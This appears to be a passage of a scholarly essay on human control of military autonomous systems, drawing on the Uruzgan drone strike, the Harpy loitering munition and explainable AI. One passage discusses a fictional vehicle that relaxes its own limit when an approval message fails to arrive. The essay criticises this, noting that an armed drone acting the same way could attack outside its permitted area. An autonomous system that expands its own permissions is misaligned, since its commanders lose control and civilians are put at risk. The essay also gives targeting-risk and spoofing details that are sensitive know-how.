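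The controller also heard his own suspicion repeated back to him. He had spoken of tactical manoeuvring at 05:03, the Predator pilot overheard him, and nine minutes later the pilot reported tactical movement as something he could see. It is possible to put rough numbers on the mistake:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if they are fighters ÷ chance of the report if they are civilians)

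Suppose the controller began with even odds that the people in a convoy were fighters. If an independent observer is three times as likely to report tactical movement when watching fighters as when watching civilians, his report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A report that sounds identical over the radio would leave the probability at 50 per cent if it came from an observer who would say the same about any convoy he had heard was hostile.

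The crew made a related mistake about weapons. When they could not see any, the pilot suggested that the men had hidden them in their clothes, so seeing no weapons became a further reason for suspicion. But if seeing a weapon makes it more likely that people are fighters, looking and not seeing one must make it less likely. Suppose again that the odds are even, that a crew would spot a weapon 60 per cent of the time among fighters, and that it would wrongly report one 10 per cent of the time among civilians. If it reports none, the probability that the people are fighters is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 per cent. If fighters usually hide their weapons and the crew would spot one only 20 per cent of the time, the probability is about 47 per cent, which is closer to even but still below it.

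The controller did know that the vehicles were driving west. They were at least 12 kilometres from his team when the helicopters fired. Yet according to the U.S. Forces-Afghanistan findings, the commander lacked a clear understanding of where the vehicles were, which way they were going and who was in them. The transcript includes the controller's radio traffic with the crew, but not what he said to the commander beside him, so it doesn't show at what point the information about their direction was lost.

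The commander might also have learned the truth from the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, which was receiving the video too. Command posts were supposed to analyse what drone crews sent, but the investigation found that these "poorly functioning" posts gave the commander no accurate analysis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

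By 07:40 the crew, a screener and the controller agreed about the adolescents, so their awareness overlapped more on that point than it had two hours earlier. The crew and the controller had also wrongly agreed from the start that these people were fighters. Endsley's methods would have revealed this error because they compare answers with the facts, but a measure of agreement alone would have given the team a good score. Stanton and colleagues' approach would have shown that everything the screeners knew had to pass through a crew that wanted to strike.

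Holder attributes the distortion to the team's focus on collecting evidence of hostile intent, which the rules of engagement required before troops could use force. He argues that this focus led people to stop asking who was in the vehicles. He doesn't accuse them of knowingly attacking civilians. He also warns that a single case can't show how common this is, since no other drone operation is public in such detail.

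### Who is responsible when nobody knew everything

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The screener could truthfully say that he had reported a child and did not control the strike, while the commander who authorised it could say that he had a poor picture of the vehicles.

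One solution is to combine what each person knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeals court accepted that a company can be treated as having the combined knowledge of its employees, even if no single employee knows it all. This could support a claim for compensation against a state, but it does not help a war crimes prosecutor, who has to show what a particular person knew and intended. McHale's investigation found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, according to Holder. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the force, reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, admonished two junior officers, and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew.

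The alternative is to require that one named person receive every legally decisive fact before an attack: who the target is, which civilians are near, what the weapon will do there, and what has changed since the last check. This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, under which at least one person must understand both the system and its effects. It is stricter than pattern 2, under which only the crew as a whole must have complete awareness. In Uruzgan, the crew and screeners had between them noticed the children and the direction of travel, but the commander still lacked a clear picture. Stanton and colleagues could accept the stricter requirement, since they hold that each person's view of the situation must be sufficient for that person's task, and the commander's task was to decide whether to attack.

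A fair objection is that this rule makes the named person a moral crumple zone, blamed whenever others fail to tell him something. The rule therefore also needs to make everyone else responsible for passing facts on unchanged. Another objection is that one person becomes a bottleneck. That is a serious problem in missile defence, where there is little time to decide, but this team had nearly four hours.

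The rule also fails if the named person receives only a relayed description. A commander who hears "two adolescents" has formally been told about the children, but he also needs to know the screener's original wording and any disagreement about it. He should be able to question the screener directly.

Even this would not have been enough in Kunduz in 2015, when an American gunship fired 211 rounds at a Doctors Without Borders hospital, killing 42 people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels* reports that the aircrew had watched the building for 68 minutes, but neither they nor the troops on the ground knew it was a hospital. The charity had already given the American military the hospital's coordinates. The named person therefore also needs a duty to ask for facts held outside the crew, such as the list of protected sites.

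### Software that passes on the messages

Armed forces now want AI to do some of this relaying and summarising. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, expect future command systems to merge many streams of information and quickly generate possible plans. They argue that commanders already depend on their staff because the situation is too complex for one person to understand. They also warn that people could merely supervise the AI's output, without understanding it or being able to intervene meaningfully. Their system is a concept, and they report no experiment in which such a system passed information through a command team.

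They describe two existing checks on understanding. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates repeat the mission and the commander's intent in their own words, and in a back briefing they explain how they will carry it out. Both check whether subordinates have understood what was passed down the chain of command, but the Uruzgan failure was in information being passed up it. An equivalent check would have had the commander say back what he believed about the vehicles while the screeners listened, and someone might then have corrected him about the children. Software that repeats a message probably doesn't give the same assurance, since it can fluently restate an error.

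Software could reduce the number of people who relay information to the commander. If three people relay a caveat in turn and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, it reaches the commander intact only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). A system that sent the screener's own words straight to the commander would avoid this loss, and could alert him when somebody changed "child" to "adolescent".

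But a system that produces a single summary could make things worse. At 07:40 it might have shown "21 men, 2 adolescents, weapons seen", which would have matched the latest entries but left out the dispute. Several AI agents reading the same log could also appear to the commander to confirm a report independently, as the pilot did when he repeated the controller's suspicion. Richard and colleagues point out that such agents can hand tasks to one another, so a message might pass through relays that nobody on the team knows about. A developer could test for this by replaying the Uruzgan messages and checking whether the commander's screen at 08:45 still shows the child that the screener reported at 05:37.

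## Anticipatory awareness when instructions are given in advance

The crew over Uruzgan watched the convoy on camera for almost four hours and could have corrected its mistake at any point before the helicopters fired. A commander who releases a weapon to work alone can't act on anything she learns after release. This is prior control (pattern 3 in the framework of van Diggelen and colleagues). It requires anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine before release what situations the weapon may meet, how it will behave in them, and what would matter morally.

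Anticipatory awareness differs from projection, the third level of Endsley's model, which starts from something the operator can already see, such as a truck driving towards a bridge. A commander giving instructions in advance has to think of things that are not yet visible, such as the school bus that crosses the bridge on weekday afternoons, even if it is early morning and the road is empty. An operator who misjudges the truck, the usual kind of error in projection, can correct her judgment by watching it. Anticipation mostly fails because the commander never thought of something at all, so there is no judgment to correct.

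### A funeral on the route

Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a person at a base who sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude. She knows that the village has sacred buildings, so she sets a route that avoids them. She has then already made the moral decision about those buildings, and the drone does not have to make it. By their test, she had meaningful control if the situation she imagined at release matched the one the drone met. If the drone comes across a funeral procession, which she had not foreseen and had given no instructions about, her anticipatory awareness was faulty and she may have lost control.

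The match only has to cover what matters morally, so it makes no difference whether she pictured the right number of houses. An instruction can also cover a situation that its author never imagined. If she had told the drone to climb to 300 metres over any group of more than ten people, it would not have disturbed the mourners, even though she had been thinking of the market. But thinking of funerals would not have helped her if the drone couldn't detect a procession. The next section covers knowledge of how the system behaves.

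A bigger problem is that the test can be applied only after the flight, and its result depends partly on luck. Suppose one commander asks the village elders what is planned for the day, and her drone then encounters the funeral of a man who died that morning. Another commander asks nobody, assumes the streets will be empty, and happens to be right. By a literal reading of the test, the careless commander had control and the careful one did not.

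It seems better to ask, before release, how likely a serious mismatch is, given what the commander has done to find out. This is also closer to the legal standard, which is based on the information reasonably available to her at the time. Van Diggelen and colleagues set a higher standard, since they want her to anticipate *all* moral risks across the possible scenarios. They accept that this is nearly impossible in an unpredictable place. It is probably impossible in a quiet one too, so somebody has to decide how much unforeseen risk is acceptable.

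### From imagined situations to instructions

Before releasing the drone over the village, the commander could work through these steps:

1. **Generate scenarios.** She asks who will be outdoors at that hour and on that day of the week, and checks her guesses with someone who knows the village.
2. **Mark the ones that matter morally.** A stray dog on the route probably does not matter, but a crowd that might panic does.
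3. **Write an instruction or prohibition for each.** The instruction has to refer to something the drone can detect.
4. **Set expiry and abort conditions.** Her permission ends at a fixed time, and earlier if, for example, the drone loses its position.
5. **Release the drone,** after a last check that nothing has changed since step 1.

The result might look like this:

| Imagined situation | Why it matters | Instruction | What the drone has to detect |
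|---|---|---|---|
| People praying at the shrine | Disturbs worship | Stay 200 metres away | Its own position |
| A busy market | Could cause panic | Climb to 300 metres over groups of more than ten | People, roughly counted |
| Families in their courtyards | Invades their privacy | Switch the camera off over the marked houses | Its own position |
| Someone shoots at the drone | It could crash onto people | Leave along the river | Damage or gunfire |
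| Anything else | Unknown | Climb and return to base | That the situation is unusual |

The last row is the hardest for the drone to follow, even though it seems to cover everything she has forgotten. The drone would have to recognise that a situation fits none of the other rows, and software that mistakes a funeral for a market will not do so. Limits of time and place are much more dependable because the drone needs only a clock and a position fix to apply them.

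The instructions should also cover cases in which doing nothing would be wrong. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) gives the example of an unmanned vessel that passes a stranded boat carrying the commander's fellow citizens. If the commander has not considered whether the vessel should help them even if this reveals its position, the vessel will probably sail past.

### Playbooks, directives and simulations

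Christopher Miller's playbooks are based on an idea from team sports. Instead of writing each plan from scratch, the operator calls a "play" that others have worked out in advance, such as "search the road and come home", and specifies which road and for how long. Several people can think through a play's moral problems without time pressure and improve it after each use. The danger is that an operator using a play designed for villages in general can easily stop thinking about the particular village. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention playbooks as a form of prior control, but cite no results on whether operators who use them foresee more.

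Devitt proposes a more formal document, the advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets down which treatments she would refuse if she could no longer speak for herself. The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They would work through scenarios together and agree on what may trigger an action and what must halt it. Once the system is out of contact, it would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

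- a description of the system and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can work
- the authorised types of mission and their parameters
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures
- what to do about a damaged machine
- records for a later review

This list has no separate entry for civilians or for an expiry time. Both could go under mission parameters or legal rules, and Devitt leaves the details to each state. But a commander who used the list as a form could complete every section without considering the civilians who live in the area.

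Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients, such as those with dementia, but that there is ample evidence they have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt replies that machines can be restricted to a few functions and, unlike patients, will not change their minds. The first point is convincing, but the second seems to count against giving machines advance directives. A machine that can't deviate from its directive will carry out an instruction that no longer makes sense, whereas a doctor who sees that a directive does not fit the case can ask the family what the patient would have wanted.

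A commander can also test her plan in simulation before she signs it. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that course-of-action simulation, in which she runs the plan under varied conditions, could aid anticipatory awareness. Devitt also suggests changing the simulation's speed, slowing a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds so that people can follow each decision, and speeding up an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks so that it holds their attention. An add-on for a military wargame can already corrupt sensor readings and delay messages, though Devitt notes that it needs more development. A simulation is good at combining known elements in ways that nobody has thought of, such as a market day with a broken sensor, but it will not include an event such as a funeral unless somebody has put it in.

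The psychologist Gary Klein, with David Snowden and Chew Lock Pin, uses the term *anticipatory thinking* to mean preparing for problems that people may not understand clearly until they meet them. This is a more modest aim than prediction and suits war better. A ship's captain who posts an extra lookout in fog is preparing without knowing what the ship will meet. But much of this preparation consists of directing attention, which helps only while someone is still there to watch. Under prior control, the commander can prepare for the unknown only by setting margins and limits, such as a greater distance from houses or an earlier return.

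There is very little evidence that any of these methods improves foresight. Neither Van Diggelen and colleagues nor Devitt reports an experiment in which commanders who used one of them foresaw more of the situations a machine later encountered. A group with a checklist would plausibly think of more possibilities than a tired officer working alone, but a long document can also give that officer false confidence.

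### How often the unforeseen turns up

A simple model shows what limits on a mission achieve. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that morally relevant encounters which the instructions do not cover occur at random, at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The chance that the machine meets at least one is:

P = 1 − exp(−r × area × time)

With r = 0.002 and an area of 25 square kilometres, one such encounter occurs every 20 hours on average. The chance of at least one is about 10 per cent over two hours and 33 per cent over eight.

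The commander can reduce this risk by shrinking the area, shortening the time or thinking of more situations in advance. Suppose that morally relevant encounters occur at a total rate of 0.02 and that her instructions cover nine in ten of them, which leaves r = 0.002. For an eight-hour flight to carry the same risk as a two-hour flight, her instructions would have to cover 39 in 40. She can't count the situations she hasn't thought of, so she can't know whether her instructions cover that many. But she can set a timer for two hours, and an inspector can check that she did.

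Limits substitute for foresight in this sense. Restricting the type of target similarly lowers r. A weapon that attacks only tanks can fly over a funeral without harming anyone, so its commander does not have to foresee funerals unless a tank might be near one.

Limits on time and area give much less protection in a town. If r were a thousand times higher there, ten minutes over a single square kilometre would carry a risk of about 28 per cent.

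The commander's information about the situation becomes outdated during the mission, but the model also assumes that it stays as good as it was at release. If r starts at 0.002 and rises by 0.001 every hour, the risk is about 14 per cent over two hours and 70 per cent over eight. Long missions are therefore probably riskier than the simple formula suggests.

The formula assumes that encounters happen independently of the weapon, as when a drone comes across a funeral. It fails against an enemy who adapts, because soldiers move to avoid weapons or mislead them. An enemy who works out that a weapon attacks a certain kind of vehicle can park one beside a clinic in the first five minutes of a mission, so cutting the mission from eight hours to two gives little protection. The more faithfully a machine follows its instructions, the easier it is to predict, both for its commander and for an enemy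 who has seen it in action a few times.

### The Harpy

The standard example of prior control is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes the Harpy as a "fully autonomous" fire-and-forget weapon with a seeker that homes in on radar signals.

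StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) adds that an operator can also use onboard cameras to steer the Harpy to a target that gives off no signal. This is doubtful, because IAI markets the smaller Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both a camera seeker and a radar seeker, so the full-sized Harpy presumably has only a radar seeker. According to Shephard Media's *IAI launches Mini Harpy loitering munition* (2019), the Mini Harpy also lets its operator keep control until the last moment and call off an attack. An operator who uses it that way has real-time control.

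Published figures for how long the Harpy can fly differ a great deal:

| Source | Endurance |
|---|---|
| Van Diggelen and colleagues | 2 hours |
| Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, cited in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* | 2.5 hours, over more than 300 miles |
| StrategyPage, on the newer NG version | 9 hours |
| Palladyne AI, a vendor | Up to 9 hours |

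The lower figures probably describe the older version. The difference matters because van Diggelen and colleagues say that the Harpy's loitering time is limited to help its user's foresight, as she only has to predict two hours ahead. With the invented numbers above, increasing the time to nine hours would raise the risk of an unforeseen encounter from 10 to 36 per cent. Their explanation also doesn't fit well with IAI's brochure, which lists "extended loitering capability" as a selling point. The limit is more likely set by how long the weapon's fuel lasts. A commander who can't predict that far ahead would have to set a shorter limit herself, if the system allows a shorter setting.

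The American HARM missile also homes in on radars, but according to Brookings it flies for only about four and a half minutes. In the same model, the risk over that time is about 0.4 per cent. Both weapons detect a signal and follow it, so for the commander they differ mainly in how far ahead she has to think.

She also has to think about more places. IAI advertises that an armed force can launch the Harpy without knowing where the target is. This is useful because air-defence crews move their radars, but it means the commander has to consider every spot in the search area where such a radar might be, from a bare hilltop to a lorry next to a block of flats. The seeker responds to radio signals, which carry no information about the people nearby. Some of those signals could also come from an ally's radar of the same model. Van Diggelen and colleagues say the Harpy is not meant for highly unpredictable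 environments such as cities, so its users have to draw the search area carefully to exclude them.

Radar crews were among the first to adapt to weapons of this kind. StrategyPage reports that they switch their radars off after a few seconds, before a missile can get a fix on them. But a munition that circles for hours can wait for the next signal. Crews might next use decoy transmitters. Brookings, citing a UNIDIR report on spoofing, warns that an enemy could feed a loitering munition misleading data so that it crashes away from its target or flies back to its launch site.

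It is hard to say how well commanders have anticipated the effects of instructions given in advance. IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat", but its brochure describes no missions. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that it remains unclear whether armed forces have ever used systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

### Whether prior control is meaningful control

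People who accept prior control argue that it lets commanders decide while they have time to think. Devitt points out that training can speed up soldiers' reactions, but it cannot speed up careful deliberation in the same way. Before a mission, a commander can consult a lawyer, sleep on the decision and change her mind. Devitt adds that people can feel responsible for the results of their actions long afterwards, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting. The Uruzgan strike showed that live video does not guarantee good judgement.

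Bode and Watts take the opposite view and urge states to keep "real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions. They studied 24 types of loitering munition using public sources, and argue that the further and longer a munition can search, the less its user knows about where, when and against whom it will use force. The user's control may then be more nominal than meaningful. They would also limit the duration and area of use, ban autonomous versions from populated areas, and prohibit weapons that autonomously target people. They concede that public information is too limited to show exactly how much control operators have in practice.

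This objection rests on the fact that an instruction can only cover kinds of situation, while an attack always happens in a particular one. A commander who orders a drone to attack rocket launchers on a certain road has decided about launchers as a class, but neither she nor anyone else will decide whether to attack the one with a boy asleep in the cab. Defenders could reply that artillery officers also fire at places they can't see. However, a shell lands within a minute or so at a spot the officer chose, while a Harpy might spend nine hours looking for a target that no person has picked out.

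Instructions can cover nearly everything that matters on the open sea but not in a town, and van Diggelen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The disagreement is about places in between, such as farmland with a few villages. The critics seem to have the better case there, partly because of the legal duty to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Their rule is also easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether somebody looked at the target before the attack but can't easily check whether a commander anticipated enough of what could happen. Under it, however, an armed force would have to give up some attacks whenever the enemy jams its communications, including attacks that would have harmed no civilians.

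### Meaningful human command

Some researchers prefer the term "meaningful human command". Devitt, who introduced it, argues that a commander can be responsible for deploying a machine without steering it, provided that she prepared and signed a proper directive. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the term for something looser. They start from mission command, a philosophy dating back to the Prussian army, in which the commander tells her subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits on risk, and leaves them to work out how. Hepworth and colleagues propose giving orders to machines in the same way.

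Part of this dispute is over the definition of meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the power to intervene, which excludes prior control. Van Diggelen and colleagues define it more broadly and include prior control. Hussein Abbass co-authored both papers.

But they also disagree about what the commander has to know. Devitt's directive sets out permitted actions for a range of scenarios, so somebody has to imagine the scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues want designers and officers to build legal, ethical and military constraints into the way the machine makes decisions, rather than try to predict what it will do, which they think may be impossible in some circumstances. This flexibility has some merit. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. With built-in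 constraints, the commander's foresight matters less, but a great deal depends on whether the constraints work in situations that nobody tested.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional story about an unmanned ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route partly under trees and puts concealment ahead of speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify her with a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but a radio dead zone stops the message getting through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is partway round and approves the decision.

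The researchers present this as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the commander had not anticipated a delay during radio silence, so her order covered only an ordinary delay, and the vehicle responded by relaxing one of its limits. An armed drone that did the same might attack a target outside its permitted area because its request for approval had failed to arrive, and approval afterwards would not help the people it hit. For weapons, the sensible rule is that a lost message should never expand what the machine is allowed to do.

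The story also can't show that machines are fit for mission command, because its ending is invented. The paper still uses it to revise an earlier assessment by the analyst Robert Bunker, who answered "yes and no" to whether shared understanding is possible with a machine. The paper answers "yes", in the sense of functional confidence, but agrees with Bunker that mutual trust is not possible. Mission command lets officers leave a lot unsaid because their subordinates already know much of it. A sergeant passing through a village will usually stop for a funeral without being told to, while a machine will stop only if somebody has thought of funerals, or something close enough, before it leaves.

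## Understanding how the system turns goals into actions

Under goal-based control (pattern 4 in the framework of van Diggelen and colleagues), a commander tells a drone only what to achieve, such as photographing every bridge in a valley by noon, and the drone works out the route and height. Even if she knows exactly where and when a funeral will take place in the valley, she may not know whether the drone will go around it or fly low over it to save time. If she had instead told the drone to climb over any large group of people, she would know what it would do above the funeral, as long as it could detect the crowd.

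An operator who gives a drone goals instead of specific actions has to predict both the situations it will meet and what it will do in them, so her errors compound. Suppose she anticipates 90 per cent of the morally relevant situations and correctly predicts the drone's choice in 90 per cent of those. She then foresees the outcome in 81 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9). If she had specified the actions and the drone had followed them faithfully, she would have foreseen the outcome in 90 per cent.

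Goal-based control does not require complicated AI. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car's navigation system, which picks the route after the driver enters a destination. The driver knows that roads lead there (anticipatory awareness) and that the system obeys basic traffic rules (system understanding), which together are enough to prevent radical surprises. They treat goals and actions as two ends of a continuum, with instructions ranging from "photograph this bridge from the north," which leaves little open, to "win the battle," which leaves almost everything open. They would not rely on pattern 4 for a goal that vague.

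### How much the operator has to understand

Van Diggelen and colleagues define system understanding in two ways that are not quite consistent. Their formal definition includes knowledge of the system's algorithms and data structures, but they then say that understanding its behaviour is enough and that the user need not be an AI expert. The second version is more sensible, because knowing how many layers a drone's neural network has does not help an operator predict what the drone will do above a funeral.

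She needs to know how the drone behaves in the situations it is likely to meet, what it cannot detect or do, and what makes it fail. For the bridge survey, she might know that the drone flies as high as it can while still getting a sharp picture, that it cannot tell mourners from shoppers, and that it descends in haze. She can then work out that on a hazy morning it may pass low over a funeral beside a bridge.

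*Through a Glass, Darkly* notes a lack of clear guidelines on how far commanders must understand AI systems, and says that off-the-shelf technology makes such understanding harder to achieve.

### Questions for the operator of a slaughterbot

The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), made to raise awareness of arms control, shows swarms of cheap microdrones that use facial recognition to kill political opponents. The user uploads photographs, and the drones find and attack the people in them. Van Diggelen and colleagues count this as goal-based control because a photograph is a loose goal. They ask how such a drone would treat bystanders, people who look alike and faces it cannot see clearly. An operator would have to answer at least these questions:

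- **Bystanders:** Does the drone detect other people at all, or only faces? If the target is in a crowd, does it wait, and what does it do if he is never alone?
- **Lookalikes:** How close does a match have to be? Could the drone attack the target's brother? Does it attack anyone above a fixed threshold, or simply the best match it finds?
- **Obscured faces:** If a man wears a scarf, does the drone leave him, come closer, or guess from his eyes?
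- **Running out of time:** Does it accept a weaker match when its battery is nearly empty?

Whether a drone attacks the best match it finds or only a match above a set threshold matters most when the target is absent. A drone that attacks the best match in a building will always find somebody to attack, whereas one with a threshold may return without attacking.

Even a threshold leaves some risk, which the operator can estimate roughly:

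expected wrong matches = people seen × faces on the list × false-match rate

Suppose the drones compare the faces of 10,000 people with 20 photographs. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, the expected number of wrong matches is 0.2. If it wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, the expected number is 2. The operator therefore needs to know both the software's error rate and the number of people in the area. An error rate that engineers measured on unrelated people will also be too low for a village where half the men are cousins, because relatives look more alike.

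Van Diggelen and colleagues think it unlikely that any operator could answer such questions well enough, so they judge the slaughterbot insufficiently controllable and unethical. They reject the idea that the operator could instead trust the manufacturer and the agency that certified the drone, because neither was close enough to the attack to know its circumstances. Their verdict does not depend on poor facial recognition, since a drone that never mistook a face could still kill everyone standing around the target. Killing political opponents would still be murder even if the operator could answer every question.

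### Predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for UNIDIR (Holland Michel, 2020), treats predictability and understandability as separate demands on military AI. A predictable system does what people expect, and an understandable one acts for reasons people can understand. A system can have one property without the other. A classifier might recognise tanks in the desert every time without its engineers knowing which features it uses. A drone may follow a few simple rules that anyone can read and still end up somewhere nobody expected.

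Holland Michel illustrates the second kind of difficulty with a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The people who send it in cannot know what it will find there, so they cannot know exactly what it will do, even if the drone is technically very predictable. The philosopher Nathan Wood answers that this is equally true of soldiers sent into a tunnel. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that the useful question is whether people can predict what the system will do *given* a particular situation. System understanding lets them make this conditional prediction, but they need anticipatory awareness to identify the situations the system may face.

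Predictability also differs from reliability. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a Red Cross paper, describes reliability as a concern with any complex system and predictability as a particular problem with autonomous ones. Suppose one drone fails on 1 flight in 100, at random, while another fails on 5 in 100, but only in fog. The second is less reliable but easier to predict. A commander can avoid its failures by keeping it on the ground in fog, but with the first drone she can only accept the risk or not use it.

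### Mental models and mode awareness

An operator predicts what a machine will do using a mental model of it, and a wrong model can still produce correct predictions for months. Suppose a drone navigates by following the river, and the villages near where it has flown are all set back from the water. Its operator notices that it never flies over villages and concludes that it avoids them. When she sends it up a valley where houses line both banks, it flies over them.

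Many machines also behave differently in different modes, so the operator has to know which mode is active. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and their cockpit automation, called this knowledge "mode awareness". They used "automation surprise" for cases where automation does something its users did not expect. For example, a drone's "resume" button might continue a search in one mode and an interrupted attack in another. An operator who is wrong about the mode could press it to look for more vehicles and instead restart an attack she had stopped.

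A machine may also change modes by itself. A drone that loses its satellite signal might switch to navigating by camera, which is less accurate, so the boundary it follows no longer quite matches the one the operator drew. If the operator has a link to the drone, her display can show the change. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "transparent feedback on system status", as Wood (2026) notes. But under pattern 4 there may be no link, so she has to know before release which modes exist, what triggers each one, and what each one changes.

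Lessons from cockpit automation probably apply to newer AI too, even though most cockpit automation is more deterministic. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) points out that users cannot always tell automated systems from autonomous ones and may face very similar problems with both. People are also unlikely to find it easier to keep track of modes in a machine that is harder to predict.

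### Training and stated limits

Operators can build a mental model of the drone through training, but they will learn little about its failures if they only see it succeed. An instructor could pause a simulation when the drone reaches the houses on the river and ask the trainee what it will do next before resuming. A wrong answer would reveal an error in her mental model before she relied on it in a real operation. The instructor should choose cases where the drone is known to go wrong, but also tell trainees how rare these are. If 10 of 50 training flights end badly but only 1 in 1,000 real flights does, trainees may learn how the drone fails but greatly overestimate how often.

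A manufacturer or test team can also write the limits down. Wood (2026) describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when Wood expects farmers to be off their machines. The limit is useful because it refers to things she can check. A warning that "accuracy may fall on data unlike the training data" is probably also true of this weapon, but she couldn't tell from it where not to use the weapon.

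The operator still has to apply the limit to each place. In many countries farmers work through the night at harvest time, so under a rule that is safe in March, the weapon could kill somebody in August. Her settings can also change the limits. On soft ground a tank may cause too little vibration for the weapon to detect, and Wood suggests she might then switch off the vibration sensor. The weapon will find more tanks, but it will make one fewer check before attacking a vehicle, and she ought to know what that check was ruling out.

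### Explanations and transparent displays

Explainable AI, one of the requirements of pattern 4, is a set of methods for helping people understand a system's outputs. A common one is a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the software. Wood (2024) retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software produced two heat maps for a picture of a husky. One marked the evidence that the picture showed a husky, and the other marked the evidence that it showed a transverse flute. The two maps looked very similar. An operator who saw only the first would probably find it convincing, even though it showed only which parts of the image influenced the software, not whether they were good evidence.

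A fuller explanation might avoid this problem, but the operator may not have time to read it. During an unsupervised mission, nobody is there to read it at all. Wood doubts that explanations could help much before a mission either, because a list of everything that might influence the machine would be too long to use.

She doesn't need the whole list, though. When she tests her plan in simulation, she could run the drone's actual software on the situations she has imagined, such as a rocket launcher parked beside a house, to see how it responds. This would give her predictions, which suit her purpose better than explanations. The method has limits, which Wood's argument helps to identify. The software may respond differently to a real launcher seen from another angle or in worse light, so she should vary these details and treat a result that changes easily as a warning.

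Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model for systems that people can watch. It applies Endsley's three levels to the machine itself. The sample messages here are invented.

| Level | What the operator learns | Message from a drone searching for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and trying to achieve | "Searching north road. 22 minutes of battery left." |
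| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it is working under | "East road skipped: trees block the camera." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain this is | "Village in 4 minutes. More false detections likely there." |

The third message is the most useful to an operator who may have to step in, because she learns in time to act that the drone is about to enter a place where it performs worse. The second could also help her predict what the drone will do, because a drone that skips roads under trees will presumably skip the next one too.

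More information is not always better. Puscas warns that dashboards which reveal part of an AI's process bring complexities of their own, and that these can compromise human control. A simple average can also hide whether a transparent display works. Suppose an agent proposes 20 plans, of which 5 are bad, and operators accept or reject each one:

| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Correct decisions |
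|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 13 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 15 of 20 |
| Plan with reasons and forecasts | 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 16 of 20 |

In this invented result, the fuller display improves the overall score, but one more bad plan gets through. That could be a good exchange for a supply convoy. If the plans are attacks, rejecting a good one may lose a target while accepting a bad one may kill a family, so the plainer display is safer. (A later section covers people's tendency to accept recommendations too readily.)

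### Armies already use what they cannot explain

Some object that armies lawfully use soldiers, dogs and shells, which all do things no commander can fully explain, so software shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. Much of this objection comes from Wood's 2024 article, though its claim is narrower. He argues that explainability mainly helps the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults, and is far less relevant to those who deploy it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and in many others the AI is simple enough to be transparent. For systems that are opaque, he thinks it matters much more that a trained human handler can predict what the system will do. He says he is not arguing against explainable AI.

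Wood's main analogy is a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect its reasons, but a handler who has trained with it for a long time knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain dog behavior better than the handler but predict this dog's behavior less well. Wood makes the same point with his pet, Buddy, whose sniffing he sorts into six kinds. A stranger with a written description of all six would mostly be unable to tell them apart. Wood also fears that armed forces will treat explainability as a formality, and then give a system to people who have barely worked with it.

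This is a good argument against requiring operators to explain each of a machine's outputs, but not against requiring them to understand the system, because the dog's handler knows the animal's behaviour, its limits and what sets it off. Wood's 2026 article likewise makes competence a condition of control. The NGO Article 36, on the other side of the debate, agrees that understanding matters, arguing that users who lack sufficient understanding of a system will lose predictability.

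Wood gives the example of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames failures of teamwork and communication, since the ship's Aegis combat system was not opaque in principle. But the account he quotes also mentions "overconfidence in the abilities of the system" and a poor interface. A crew that overrates its system has a faulty mental model of it, even if an engineer could easily have explained the software.

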